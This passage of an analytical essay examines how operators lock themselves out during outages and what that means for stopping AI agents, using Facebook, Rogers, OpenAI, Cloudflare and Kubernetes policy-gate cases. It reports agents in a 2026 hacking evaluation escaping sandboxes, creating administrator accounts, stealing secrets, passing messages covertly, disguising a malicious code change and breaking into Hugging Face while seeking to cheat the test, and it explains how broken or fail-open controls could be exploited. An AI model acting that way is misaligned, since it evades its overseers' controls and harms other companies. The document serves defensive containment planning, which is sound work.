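B > r × d × h

B is the loss that hardening prevents in an average year, r is the number of lockouts per year, d is the hours that hardening adds to each lockout, and h is the harm per hour. Suppose a company locks itself out once in ten years, hardening adds three hours, and each hour costs $20 million. The delay costs an average of 0.1 × 3 × $20 million = $6 million a year. A large company could easily lose more than that to a break-in, so it should keep the hardening.

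The premises of this reasoning are that lockouts are rare, that hardening prevents something worse, and that the delay is tolerable. All three are plausible for Facebook in 2021. On the day of the outage, Facebook (2021) reported no evidence that anyone's data had been compromised. Users couldn't post for an afternoon and businesses lost sales, but Facebook didn't describe any problem inside the data centers that was getting worse as the outage continued.

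The argument defends only the part of the delay that hardening causes. It doesn't justify out-of-band access that fails along with the backbone, or a management network that runs over the core. Rogers's customers waited for hours while staff tried to get to their own routers, and the shared core gave them no extra security in return. (It did save money, since a separate network costs more to build.)

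Suppose operators need to stop an AI agent that keeps acting while they are locked out. What follows is an inference, because neither outage tested it.

It is, if anything, more plausible here that hardening prevents something worse. In July 2026 OpenAI's responders had to remove administrator accounts that models had created. A laboratory that weakened its login checks to speed up recovery would help this kind of agent. Locked doors stop thieves and disloyal employees, who may well want to steal a model. But they do little to contain an agent without a body, and they delay the people who have come to switch it off.

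The assumption that lockouts are rare is harder to defend. Facebook's lockout required both an unlucky command and a bug in the tool that should have caught it. A laboratory responding to an alarm deliberately blocks networks and revokes credentials, often in a hurry, and any of these steps might lock out its own staff. Nobody can reliably estimate r for AI laboratories, but an estimate based on ordinary outages is probably too low.

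The weakest premise is that the delay is tolerable. It was already false at Rogers, where a large proportion of customers couldn't reach 9-1-1. With an agent, h, the harm per hour, also isn't constant. Suppose an agent needs two hours to copy a secret file to an outside server. If hardening delays the stop from the first hour to the fourth, the agent gets the whole file. If it delays the stop from the third hour to the sixth, the agent already has the file, so the delay doesn't affect that theft. The average harm per hour is therefore a poor guide, because operators need to know whether they can get in before the agent does something they can't reverse. A three-hour delay is six times the 30 minutes that OpenAI allows its responders.

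The delay may still be tolerable if the lockout also cuts off the agent. Facebook's data centers lost their internet connection at the same moment that engineers lost access to them. An agent running in one of them could have kept computing, and perhaps damaged things nearby, but it couldn't have attacked another company. A complete network block has the same effect, so staff can take their time. A lockout is dangerous when it stops the responders but not the agent. For example, responders might revoke every credential they know of, including their own, while the agent still holds one they missed.

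The trade-off is also less strict than Facebook suggests. Xona Partners note that a separate management network is easier to secure than the main one, because customers and their applications can't normally reach it. It also gives engineers a faster way in during an outage. Basing authorized staff near a critical site shortens the delay too, without removing any locks. In the post-mortem, Janardhan promises more testing, more drills and greater resilience so that such events happen as rarely as possible. These measures lower r, but a laboratory that has to stop an agent also needs to lower d.

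## Monitoring, login checks and policy gates that blocked the fix

Facebook's and Rogers's outages began with routine network work, but a lockout can also begin in software that a company installed for protection. In December 2024, a new monitoring tool cut OpenAI's engineers off from their own clusters. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack, had two outages in late 2025 that started in its security systems, and in one, a check for bots stopped customers from logging in. Policy gates, which inspect changes to a cluster, have repeatedly blocked changes that would have repaired the cluster.

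### OpenAI, December 11, 2024

As part of an effort to improve reliability, OpenAI built a telemetry service to collect measurements and better monitor its Kubernetes control planes. The service made every machine in a cluster send resource-intensive requests to the API servers, the part of the control plane that receives all instructions and queries. Each request used more resources in larger clusters.

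*Breaking down OpenAI's outage* (Mauskop, 2024) explains how this can happen. Mauskop works at Render, a cloud hosting company that has had similar outages. Telemetry tools usually run one copy on each machine, and each copy may begin by requesting a list of the programs running there. Kubernetes doesn't sort its records by machine, so to produce that list it has to read the record of every program in the cluster and discard those on other machines.

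If a cluster has n machines with p programs each, one request reads n × p records. All n machines send one, so:

records read = n × (n × p) = n²p

With 30 programs per machine, a cluster of 100 machines reads 300,000 records, and a cluster of 5,000 machines reads 750 million. Making the cluster 50 times larger therefore makes the load 2,500 times greater. OpenAI hasn't said which requests its service made, so these figures are only an illustration.

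The service had worked as expected the day before on a test cluster, which was too small to show the problem. Engineers had also checked how much memory and processing power it would use, but not how much load it would put on the API servers. Overload is hard to catch in testing, according to Surfing Complexity, because the software passes every functional test. Even a trial with some real traffic can miss a fault that appears only under full load.

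OpenAI's *Elevated Error Rate for ChatGPT and API* (2024) describes a similar failure 16 days earlier, when a change to some Kubernetes labels caused the networking software to recompute its data. Small clusters coped, but the control planes of three of the largest stopped responding. Engineers moved work out of those clusters by hand, which was harder without working control planes. OpenAI then locked that kind of label change and froze certain infrastructure deployments. These measures didn't stop the telemetry service deployment, a different change that also overloaded the control planes.

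DNS caching hid the damage during the rollout. Each machine cached recent DNS answers, so services could still find one another after the control plane failed, until the records expired over about 20 minutes. The rollout continued in the meantime because its health checks covered the services, which still looked healthy, but did not adequately cover the clusters themselves. Once the caches were empty, all the machines queried the DNS servers, which put even more load on the control plane.

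OpenAI's engineers found the cause of their outage in three minutes, whereas Rogers had needed about 14 hours. Alerts fired at 3:13 p.m. Pacific time, and the engineers knew the cause by 3:16, when customers were only starting to notice problems. The rollout still ran until 3:20, and the disruption peaked at 3:40. The first cluster didn't recover until 4:36, 80 minutes after the engineers knew what to remove, and the last recovered at 7:38.

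The command to remove the service had to go through the API servers that the service had overwhelmed. OpenAI calls this the "locked out effect" and blames it for the slow recovery.

The engineers tried three remedies in parallel. They shrank the clusters so that fewer machines sent requests, added API servers to work through the backlog, and blocked network access to the Kubernetes administration interface, which they were trying to reach themselves. The block stopped new requests from the telemetry programs and gave the servers time to recover. Engineers could then presumably get their own command through before the load built up again. They eventually regained enough control to remove the service, though some clusters needed more manual work because many services were restarting and downloading files at once.

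OpenAI hasn't said which remedy helped most. Surfing Complexity notes that any of them could have made things worse, and Mauskop suspects that adding API servers may have. OpenAI wrote in its post-mortem that DNS needs the API server to look up names, but according to Mauskop, a standard Kubernetes DNS server needs it only when starting up and afterwards answers from memory. Render discovered this in January 2022, when its engineers rebooted overloaded control-plane machines that also ran DNS, and the DNS servers couldn't start again. Adding API servers at OpenAI may have restarted DNS in the same way, although the original overload could also have done so. The Kubernetes engineer who writes ahmet.im guesses instead that OpenAI was using a DNS server of its own design.

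Render has since moved DNS off its control-plane machines. When a telemetry service overwhelmed several of Render's control planes in May 2024, customers' programs kept running. The separation protects users, but it doesn't help an engineer who needs the control plane to remove something.

OpenAI admitted that it had no way to guarantee access to the API servers under such a load. It promised break-glass mechanisms that would give engineers access "in any circumstances". Kubernetes can already put administrators' requests ahead of those from programs, which helps "a little bit", according to ahmet.im. OpenAI hasn't said whether it used this feature.

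Six months later, OpenAI lacked a different kind of emergency access. On June 9, 2025, a routine operating-system update disconnected many of its GPU servers, which run its models, from the network. OpenAI wrote that it had no break-glass tool for quickly reconnecting them and that this lengthened the recovery, which took more than 15 hours. Emergency access to the control plane, which OpenAI had promised, is of little use when the machines it controls are unreachable. This fault was in the network settings of individual machines, so OpenAI hadn't necessarily broken that promise.

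The telemetry service was a monitoring tool. It didn't restrict any AI system, and none was misbehaving. But a laboratory that wants to watch its agents more closely might well install a program on every machine, and if that program queries the control plane, the load will grow with the number of machines in the same way. OpenAI's alerts worked, so its engineers could still see part of the problem, but they couldn't roll back or deploy. A command to stop a particular job would probably have failed too, because such commands normally go through the same API servers.

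### Cloudflare, November 18 and December 5, 2025

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors. Each request passes through a proxy, software that applies the website owner's security settings before forwarding the request. One part of the proxy, Bot Management, uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model needs a file that lists the request traits it uses. Cloudflare rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network to keep up with attackers.

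The November outage began with a change to database permissions that was partly meant to improve security, according to Cloudflare's chief executive in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025). After the change, the query that builds the bot file returned duplicate entries. The file normally listed about 60 traits, but the duplicates pushed it over the proxy's limit of 200, and the proxy crashed instead of ignoring the file. Visitors to many websites saw only an error page.

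At first the network kept recovering and failing again. Only part of the database had the new permissions, so each new file was good or bad depending on which part had produced it. Engineers suspected an attack, especially since Cloudflare's status page, which runs outside the company's infrastructure, happened to go down too. They stopped producing the file at 14:24 UTC, about three hours after the first errors. At 14:30 they sent out an older version that worked, and all services were back by 17:06.

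Website owners manage their settings through Cloudflare's dashboard. Most of the dashboard still worked, but its login page relied on Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots, and Turnstile didn't load. Customers who were already logged in could keep working, as could those with an API token, which lets a program change settings without the login page. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan for preventing further outages, acknowledges that everyone else lost access "in the moment of most need to make critical changes".

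Logins failed from 11:30 to 13:10 and again from 14:40 to 15:30. Prince attributes the first failure to Workers KV, a data store that the dashboard used and that sat behind the broken proxy. Logins returned when engineers routed Workers KV around the proxy. The second failure began after Cloudflare had replaced the bad file. Customers repeatedly trying to log in overloaded the dashboard until engineers gave it more capacity. Responders at an AI laboratory might overload their own login service in the same way just after someone repairs it.

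For some customers, this was a self-lockout in the strict sense. An older version of the proxy, which handled part of Cloudflare's traffic, kept running despite the bad file but gave every request a bot score of zero. Websites with a rule against bots then turned away real people. Their owners could have fixed this by switching off the rule, but they had to log in to do so, and the same file had broken the login page.

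Cloudflare says that in both outages its security systems also kept its own staff from tools they needed for the repair. Circular dependencies caused further delay because some internal systems were also down. Cloudflare defends its strict access controls as the right way to protect customers' data, but concedes that they slowed it down when speed mattered most. It hasn't said which tools staff couldn't reach or how long this delayed the repair.

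Part of the explanation may be Access, a Cloudflare product that checks people's identity before letting them into a company's internal applications. On November 18, most Access logins failed from the start of the outage until 13:05, though existing sessions kept working. Cloudflare said in May 2026, after rebuilding its emergency access, that it secures its own infrastructure with its own products of this kind. Staff who weren't already logged in may therefore have seen the same error page as customers. At the time of the outage, only a handful of people could use the emergency routes, which gave access to only some of the tools.

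The December outage began with an urgent security fix. React, a popular toolkit for building websites, had a serious flaw, and Cloudflare's firewall had to examine larger requests to catch attempts to exploit it. Engineers were introducing this change gradually when they noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size (Cloudflare, 2025). They didn't need the tool, so they turned it off with a kill switch designed to quickly disable a faulty firewall rule.

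Cloudflare had used the kill switch successfully before, and the engineers followed the standard procedure. But nobody had applied it to a rule that runs another set of rules. The proxy correctly skipped the rule, but then looked for results that didn't exist. The resulting errors affected customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. The bug had been in the code for years. An AI laboratory's stop command could contain a similar bug that appears only when someone first uses the command on a new type of job.

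Cloudflare declared an incident at 08:50, three minutes after the change. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and traffic was back to normal a minute later. The staff's access problems may account for some of the 21 minutes between the declaration and the reversal, but the engineers also needed time to find the cause.

In both outages the faulty change reached the whole network within seconds, because Cloudflare had built its systems to respond quickly to attackers. It has since concluded that near-instant changes are rarely necessary, and decided to introduce configuration changes gradually, as it already did with new software. This is sensible, but the quick repair in December relied on the same speed. If fixes also have to go out gradually, any fault that still gets through will last longer.

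### Policy gates that refuse their own repair

In Kubernetes, an admission controller approves or rejects changes, including new workloads. Many companies write their own rules and enforce them with a separate program, such as Kyverno or Open Policy Agent, which the API server consults through an admission webhook. If the program doesn't answer, the API server rejects the request by default ("fails closed"), according to Kubernetes.

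A gate that is down can block its own repair. When Kubernetes tries to start a new copy of the gate program, the API server sends the gate an approval request and gets no response, so the copy can't start. Kyverno's *Troubleshooting* page lists this deadlock first. It usually happens only if someone has removed the default exemption for Kyverno's own programs, or if the policies cover other components the cluster needs to run.

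In *Kyverno killed my API Server. Again*, zwindler (2026), an infrastructure engineer named Denis Germain, describes upgrading a staging cluster, which engineers use to try out changes before customers see them. The new version of Kubernetes stores the range of addresses for the cluster's internal services in an object called ServiceCIDR, which the API server tried to create when it first started after the upgrade.

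Germain's team had set Kyverno to inspect new objects, so the API server needed Kyverno's approval to create them. Kyverno was at an internal address, and the cluster couldn't route traffic to internal addresses until the ServiceCIDR object existed. The logs in the article show the webhook's rejection about five milliseconds after the API server started to create that object. The API server then kept crashing and restarting.

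The team had seen Kyverno deadlocks before, and its routine was to log in with an emergency credential and delete Kyverno's webhook configuration. That routine didn't help here because deleting the configuration requires a running API server.

A colleague used separate emergency access to the machine's operating system to add a start-up setting that turns off all webhooks of this kind. The API server could then create the object. The network came up, Kyverno started, and the team could remove the setting and restart normally. Germain had wanted to delete the webhook's entry directly from the cluster's database, but colleagues worried about damaging the database. The team later exempted ServiceCIDR objects and a related type from Kyverno's checks. No customers noticed the incident. zwindler admits that the team could have avoided it by reading the release notes of the version it had skipped.

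Exemptions can also disappear. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Incident on 2020-02-25* (2020) describes an upgrade in which engineers replaced a cluster's control-plane machines one at a time. The label that exempted essential system programs from Open Policy Agent's checks had somehow gone missing. One new machine came up properly, but the next had no networking because the gate had blocked the program that provides it.

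The engineers tried to roll back, but the same gate blocked the rollback. Rolling back also meant starting new machines, and each had the same problem because the engineers had restored the old version of Kubernetes without restoring the label. The cluster ran on a single working control-plane machine during the incident, which ended nine and a half hours after the fault began.

Automatic repair can make such a deadlock worse. Engineers at Venafi, a security company, were upgrading a development cluster when Open Policy Agent stopped responding. The same upgrade had worked on another cluster earlier that day. This time, one API server couldn't finish starting, so the cluster responded only intermittently. Its machines couldn't report that they were healthy, so Google's repair system kept destroying and rebuilding them, which took down every team's applications. The engineers eventually managed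 to delete the webhook configuration because the API server still answered some of the time.

A deadlock can also go unnoticed until something shuts down. *The Wonders and Woes of Webhooks (in Kubernetes)* (Noble, 2022) describes a cluster that turned off its worker machines every evening to save money and used a scheduled job to start everything again in the morning. This worked for weeks, until someone installed an application with its own webhook. That evening the webhook's program shut down with everything else, and in the morning the API server couldn't get the webhook's approval for the job that would have restarted it.

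Noble also describes a team that ran two copies of Kyverno on separate machines as a precaution. By chance, both machines were in the same part of the data center network. That part then failed, and neither copy could start again.

*We all fall down*, a blog post, retells a friend's account of a deadlock that stopped a streaming company's video processing for five days. A higher-priority security program had pushed the only copy of Kyverno off a crowded cluster. The dashboards looked normal at first because monitoring kept showing the last known values for 30 minutes. The infrastructure team lacked permission to remove the admission rules and needed another team to do it. The post is second-hand and doesn't name the company, so it is weaker evidence than the other accounts.

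The usual way to prevent these deadlocks is to exempt whatever the cluster needs to recover. But once someone exempts a group of programs, Kyverno can't apply any policy to that group. AWS's *Admission Webhook Protection* offers a narrower exemption based on the object's type and name and who is making the request. It covers networking, DNS and the signals machines send to show they are running, among other things. AWS recommends it for all production clusters but leaves it off by default.

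Kubernetes 1.36 added the policy files described in *KEP-5793* as an experimental feature (Kubernetes, 2026). Webhooks in these files can't use the cluster's internal service addresses, which prevents the loop that Germain's team ran into.

The files can still cause a lockout. A running API server ignores an invalid file and keeps the previous policies, but it won't start if a file is invalid. An operator without access to the machine then couldn't fix the file. The files can also forbid anyone from deleting other policies. This stops an intruder from removing a policy, but it also stops operators from deleting a broken one, which is the usual fix, until someone edits the file on every API server.

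### What broke each deadlock

| Case | What blocked the repair | What broke the deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2024 | Telemetry requests overloaded the API servers | Engineers cut the load, added servers and temporarily blocked the administration interface |
| Cloudflare's customers, November 2025 | The login page depended on the failed proxy | Cloudflare's engineers routed a data store around the proxy, and later added capacity |
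| Germain's staging cluster, February 2026 | The API server needed approval from a program it couldn't reach | A colleague changed the API server's settings through the operating system |

Extra capacity helps an overloaded control plane, which may accept a command as soon as the load falls, but it doesn't help when a gate refuses everything. At the Ministry of Justice, every new control-plane machine met the same refusal, and this would have continued until someone changed the rule or turned off the gate.

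Cloudflare's customers depended on a login check that only Cloudflare could repair. An AI laboratory that buys its login service from another company is in the same position. OpenAI said in 2024 that it used Microsoft's identity service, so if that service failed, OpenAI's staff could have to wait for Microsoft's engineers to fix it unless they had another way to log in.

Germain's colleague succeeded by working on the machine that ran the API server, one level below the part that had failed. Emergency access through the API server would not have helped Germain's team, no matter what privileges the credential had. OpenAI may have also worked below the failed part when it resized its clusters in December. It hasn't said how it resized them, but in the November incident it added control-plane machines with its cloud provider's help.

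These remedies could be dangerous with a hostile AI agent in the cluster, although none of these incidents involved one. The setting that fixed the staging cluster turned off every validating webhook, including any that were working properly. If a webhook were the only thing stopping an agent from starting privileged programs, the agent could start them until the engineers turned the webhook back on. The engineers would need to cut off the agent some other way before turning the webhooks off.

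A broken login check could also keep a responder from stopping an agent. An agent that had logged in before the failure could keep working, as Access users with open sessions did on November 18, while a responder without an open session couldn't log in.

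## What emergency containment cut off at an AI laboratory in 2026

Unlike the lockouts described so far, OpenAI's response to the July 2026 incident involved a misbehaving AI system. The company published unusually detailed accounts of the response, which describe how much legitimate work containment can stop even when responders can still reach their systems.

OpenAI was using a set of test tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could hack. The models worked as agents in sandboxes without direct internet access. On July 8 some of them got onto the internet, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems while looking for ways to cheat on the test. About 700 agents took part, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Redwood Research and METR, an organization that evaluates AI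 models. Most ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out the same month.

### A narrow fix, then a broad one

OpenAI had already tried to contain its agents once that month. On July 4, the agents took down the internal service that supplied their software packages by overloading it. The next day, responders found signs of an administrator-level break-in, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By 1:16 a.m. UTC on July 6, they had closed the route the agents had used, removed a credential that many research workloads shared, and had a rebuilt copy of the service running. Hacking evaluations resumed on July 7. At 12:06 a.m. UTC on July 8, agents reached the internet by another route.

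The second round began with an alert at 12:03 p.m. UTC on July 19. Responders began to stop the evaluation at 5:37 p.m., more than five and a half hours later. Between those times, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents read 956 stored secrets and took over a machine in a research cluster. OpenAI hasn't explained the gap. If its later 30-minute rule had applied to this alert, responders would have had to pause the evaluation by about 12:33 p.m., roughly two hours before the report's entry for the stolen secrets.

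The first measures on July 20 were still narrow. Responders ended six workloads that models had created, disabled 311 package repositories that agents had used to exchange messages, and deleted the agents' administrator accounts. Then came measures that also affected work unrelated to the break-in:

| Date | Containment measure | Legitimate work it also stopped |
|---|---|---|
| July 19–20 | Stop ExploitGym, then block it from running | Measurements of hacking ability, which OpenAI uses to choose safeguards before a release |
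| July 20 | Deny outbound traffic to all workloads in the affected research environment | Training and evaluation tasks that need web pages or downloads |
| From July 20 | Block the package service, then remove it | Tasks in which an agent has to install software |
| Soon after the incident | Pause frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use internet tools | Much of the research on agents |
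| By July 23 | Shut down the prototype's whole model family and lock its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Experiments on those models, including any attempt to reproduce the incident |
| July 25 | Halt all training and inference of the prototype and models derived from it | Research on persistence and on cooperation between agents |

The dates and measures come from OpenAI, which hasn't listed the projects it interrupted. The right-hand column is an inference from what OpenAI says each service or model was for.

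The traffic block ignored distinctions that OpenAI had built into the environment. Before the incident, some workloads had no internet access, while others could install packages or browse through a service that stored copies of web pages. On July 20 OpenAI cut them all off. In its first public statement, a day later, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its strict controls came "at the cost of research velocity".

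There was a good case for this. The narrow fix in early July had interrupted evaluations only briefly, but it had failed. By July 19 the agents could create new administrator credentials, so revoking the ones responders knew about wouldn't have been enough. The agents had also got out through a shared service, so it was hard to be sure that any workload using it was safe.

The broad measures halted a great deal of harmless research but missed one of the models they were meant to stop. By July 23, staff had reported that all workloads of the prototype's model family were shut down. But another checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family had been handling a little traffic, and OpenAI shut it down on July 29.

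OpenAI hasn't reported that any of these measures locked responders out of their own systems. Responders deleted accounts, ended workloads and started rebuilding the compromised cluster, so they evidently had access to at least those systems. The lack of a reported lockout is only weak evidence that they kept access to the rest, because OpenAI wasn't writing about recovery paths and METR had agreed to leave the company's response process out of its investigation. The case is good evidence that containment can stop research, but it isn't an example of operators locking themselves out.

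The stolen secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, which points to one way a lockout could happen. Replacing those credentials could stop some sensors from reporting until someone updates the sensors too, just when responders most need to watch the network. OpenAI hasn't said how it handled this.

### Restarting one workload at a time

OpenAI restored a more limited way of running code "fairly quickly", according to its August 18 update. It then checked whether each workload could safely resume. Some restarted under the new controls, and others needed further changes. The conditions for resuming covered each workload's environment, network access, prompts, monitoring and staff review. Even lower-risk hacking evaluations weren't cleared automatically.

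This is slow because someone has to examine every workload, including the many that never caused trouble. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring also adds about 20% to the computing cost of the inference it covers. But the quicker alternative is to fix the known fault and restart everything that depended on it. OpenAI had done roughly that with its hacking evaluations on July 7, and agents were back on the internet within about a day.

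On August 18, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many workloads for the Astra model. Eight days later, that run was still on hold, and OpenAI described other research as "slowly resuming".

The July incident caused only part of this delay. On August 7 OpenAI had concluded that Astra might have hacking abilities at the level its internal safety policy calls "Critical". That policy had committed the company to pausing development at that level, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although it gave both the incident and Astra as reasons for slowing down in its update. Nobody outside the company can say how much research time it lost to each.

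OpenAI moved safety and alignment workloads to the more secure environments first. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend.) It gave no reason, but probably did so because other work depended on their results. The largest run is on hold while OpenAI uses smaller training runs and evaluations to study how its models behave and whether its safeguards work. If the hold had also covered those evaluations, it would have created a circular dependency, because OpenAI would have had to lift the hold to get the evidence it needed to lift it.

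At OpenAI, people imposed the hold and could have granted exceptions, but software that released a hold only after a passing safety evaluation might not allow any. So a laboratory should decide before an emergency which evaluations it will need to end a hold and where it can run them.

Containment took resources away from safety research, but OpenAI also moved staff to security, safety and alignment during the pause. By late August it had developed a new test, based on ExploitGym, of how readily a model breaks into infrastructure. With the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, that tendency fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI must therefore have found a way to run ExploitGym tasks again, though it hasn't said when or under what restrictions.

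### A model that investigators couldn't run

Locking the weights also limited what anyone could learn about the incident. OpenAI encrypted the prototype and withdrew it from research use. Investigators from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices but couldn't query the model behind most of the attack, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

The investigators worked instead from about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, and from more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. These records are good evidence of what the agents did but much weaker evidence of why, because establishing why usually takes an experiment. For example, to learn whether the agents would have left Hugging Face alone if their instructions had explicitly ruled out other companies' systems, researchers would have to run the model again with those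 instructions.

OpenAI had strong reasons to restrict access to the model, because it had broken into another company and anyone who stole a copy could use it to do the same. Still, a laboratory can protect weights from theft without barring every use of them, for instance by running the model on an isolated machine for a few approved experiments. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a LessWrong discussion of METR's findings, one commenter saw no good reason to keep OpenAI's own researchers away from the model permanently. Another suspected the company was protecting trade secrets. These are only opinions, and OpenAI hasn't said the restriction is permanent.

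### Whether the cost of a stop makes responders hesitate

OpenAI could have acted earlier. On June 27, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to agents on an ExploitGym run, which were using the package service to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported. Within a month, OpenAI had halted that evaluation and much of the research around it.

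OpenAI hasn't explained the advice. One possible explanation is that a stop costs so much that responders put it off. The reasoning can be written as a simple rule. If p is the chance that an alarm is real, L the loss that a stop would prevent, and C the cost of stopping, then stopping is worthwhile when:

p × L > C, or p > C / L

Suppose a real escape would cost $20 million. Stopping one evaluation costs $20,000, so it is worth doing if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 0.1%. Cutting off the whole research environment costs $4 million, which raises the threshold to 20%. A responder who puts the chance at 5% should stop the evaluation but leave the environment alone. If the responder can only cut off the whole environment, they should wait, even though a real escape would continue.

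This doesn't fit the June decision very well, because the staff were considering whether to stop a single evaluation run, which should have disrupted fairly little. They more likely underestimated p. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe computer systems, so an alert about probing may have looked like the test working normally. OpenAI also says that one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but that the leaders handling the early July response didn't know how significant this was. The company blames weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings and doesn't mention the disruption from stopping.

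Timing may also have contributed. June 27 was a Saturday, and the alerts of July 5 and July 19 came on Sundays. A small on-call group probably had to make the first decision each time, without the researchers who knew the evaluation best.

A more serious concern is that staff may hesitate to stop a run at the next alarm because of the delay it could cause, though this is an inference that no source reports. OpenAI's staff now know that an incident can hold up research for weeks. They can also expect criticism if they order an unnecessary stop, while letting a suspicious run continue will usually turn out to have been the right decision.

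OpenAI's reforms address parts of this. Tools that can halt a particular evaluation or type of agent lower C. The company has also promised clearer rules about who may stop a run and who may approve its restart. Under the 30-minute rule, responders no longer have to prove that a serious alarm is real before they pause. But the rule still relies on their judgment of what counts as false. If pausing is very disruptive, a tired responder may be too quick to decide an alarm is false.

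OpenAI is also building a system that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page, and it eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. A person might delay a shutdown to avoid losing a week of research. An automatic stop avoids that delay, but it can also shut down a harmless run by mistake, so it needs to be narrow and easy to reverse.

### When the responders' own AI tools refuse

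During the same incident, another company's safety controls blocked part of Hugging Face's investigation. The intruders had moved through several of Hugging Face's internal clusters over a weekend and left a log of more than 17,000 events. The responders wanted to use AI models to reconstruct the timeline, identify which credentials the intruders had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

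Hugging Face first sent the logs to leading models that other companies host and sell access to. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the filters can't distinguish "an incident responder from an attacker". *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which Hugging Face said "refused a large part of that work".

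The responders switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. They ran it on Hugging Face's own infrastructure, which kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. The model helped them finish in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

The refusals obstructed the recovery by making it harder to see what the intruders had done, but Hugging Face hasn't said how much time it lost. Nothing in its account suggests that the refusals stopped anyone from revoking credentials or rebuilding machines. The filters belonged to other companies and Hugging Face wasn't trying to repair them, so this wasn't a self-lockout. Its position was closer to that of Cloudflare's customers in November 2025, who depended on a security check that only Cloudflare could fix.

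Hugging Face calls the problem "guardrail lockout" and advises other companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident. It adds that this isn't an argument against safety measures on hosted models. That is fair, because a filter that let through anyone claiming to be a responder would soon let through attackers too. In this incident, however, the filters hindered only the defenders, because OpenAI had switched off its own filters for the evaluation to measure the models' full abilities.

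A provider could instead check responders' identities in advance. According to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Diana Kelley, the security chief of Noma Security, argued that no leading AI company offers legitimate responders a verified way past its filters. This seems too strong, since OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program gives approved defenders access to its models for security work. But OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to the program only after the break-in. A company that waits until an attack to apply will probably get access too late, so Kelley's advice that a company keep its own tested model as a backup still makes sense.

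The same kind of filter, on GPT-5.6 Sol, at first hindered the investigators at OpenAI's offices. They needed AI to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words). OpenAI then gave them unfiltered access, which METR calls crucial to the work, and raised their usage limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute. It helped that they worked in the same building as the people who could change the settings.

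The investigators also depended on Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. If OpenAI had halted every model involved, they would have lost their main tool. But METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had disguised a harmful change to Hugging Face's code, and Sol failed to make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR saw no sign that Sol was lying, but couldn't rule it out.

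This dependence is likely to grow, because OpenAI expects models to soon do most security work, including defending against other models. A laboratory that pauses inference across its research clusters could then halt the software searching those clusters for intruders. To avoid this, responders need at least one model that the pause doesn't cover and whose filters accept attack logs, preferably from a different developer than the suspected model.

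Running that model in-house avoids refusals but depends on working machines and a way to receive the logs. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own infrastructure, parts of which the intruders had entered, and hasn't said how it kept the model separate from those parts. A laboratory should keep its backup model outside any environment it might have to cut off, and copy the logs there before it blocks the network.

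## What a control should do when it breaks

OpenAI's staff chose the containment measures of July 2026 and could lift them. But controls can also break, as Cloudflare's bot check did in November 2025, so designers have to decide in advance what happens to requests that a broken control can't check.

### Failing closed, open and stale

A control that fails closed refuses everything when it breaks. The parking brakes on heavy trucks work this way. Air pressure holds them off, so if the air leaks out, springs clamp them on and the truck stops. A Google engineer gives a computing example in The Coder Cafe, a newsletter for programmers. A particular service has to approve each reboot of a machine. If that service can't get the information it needs from another system, it rejects the request so that it never approves a risky reboot by mistake.

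A control that fails open allows everything when it breaks. Many office doors with magnetic locks unlock in a power cut so that people can escape a fire. A firewall fails open if it crashes and lets all traffic through. Barker's *Fail Open or Fail Closed?* gives arguments for both choices for firewalls. A firewall that fails closed rejects all traffic, which keeps intruders out but also cuts the company off.

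A control that fails stale keeps applying its last known good state. For example, companies use a Cloudflare program to filter internet traffic on employees' devices. According to Cloudflare's *Business Continuity Guide*, each device stores a copy of its company's policies and keeps enforcing them when it can't reach Cloudflare's management systems. Nobody can change the policies until those systems recover.

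A control that fails stale keeps using its last copy of the permissions when it can't get updates. This suits many ordinary services, because users may not even notice a short outage. But if a responder revokes an agent's permission during the outage, machines with the old copy will still accept it.

### Why agents change the choice

An online shop might reasonably fail open, since a brief loss of protection may cost it less than turning customers away. The argument for failing closed around an AI agent is that any control can break, and if it then allows everything, the agent may be able to bypass it by causing the break or taking advantage of one.

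There is some evidence that agents could exploit a broken control. On July 4, 2026, OpenAI's agents brought down a package service by overloading it, and an overloaded login check could break in a similar way. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy paper, acknowledges that its models "circumvented controls intended to isolate them" that month. Neither fact shows that an agent has deliberately waited for a control to fail. But a broken control is easier to get past than a working one, so a model that looks for gaps would probably find this one too.

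A control that fails open can also stay broken for longer, because everyone's work continues and the fault may go unnoticed until someone checks. A control that fails closed stops people's work, and they report it within minutes.

### What each mode costs

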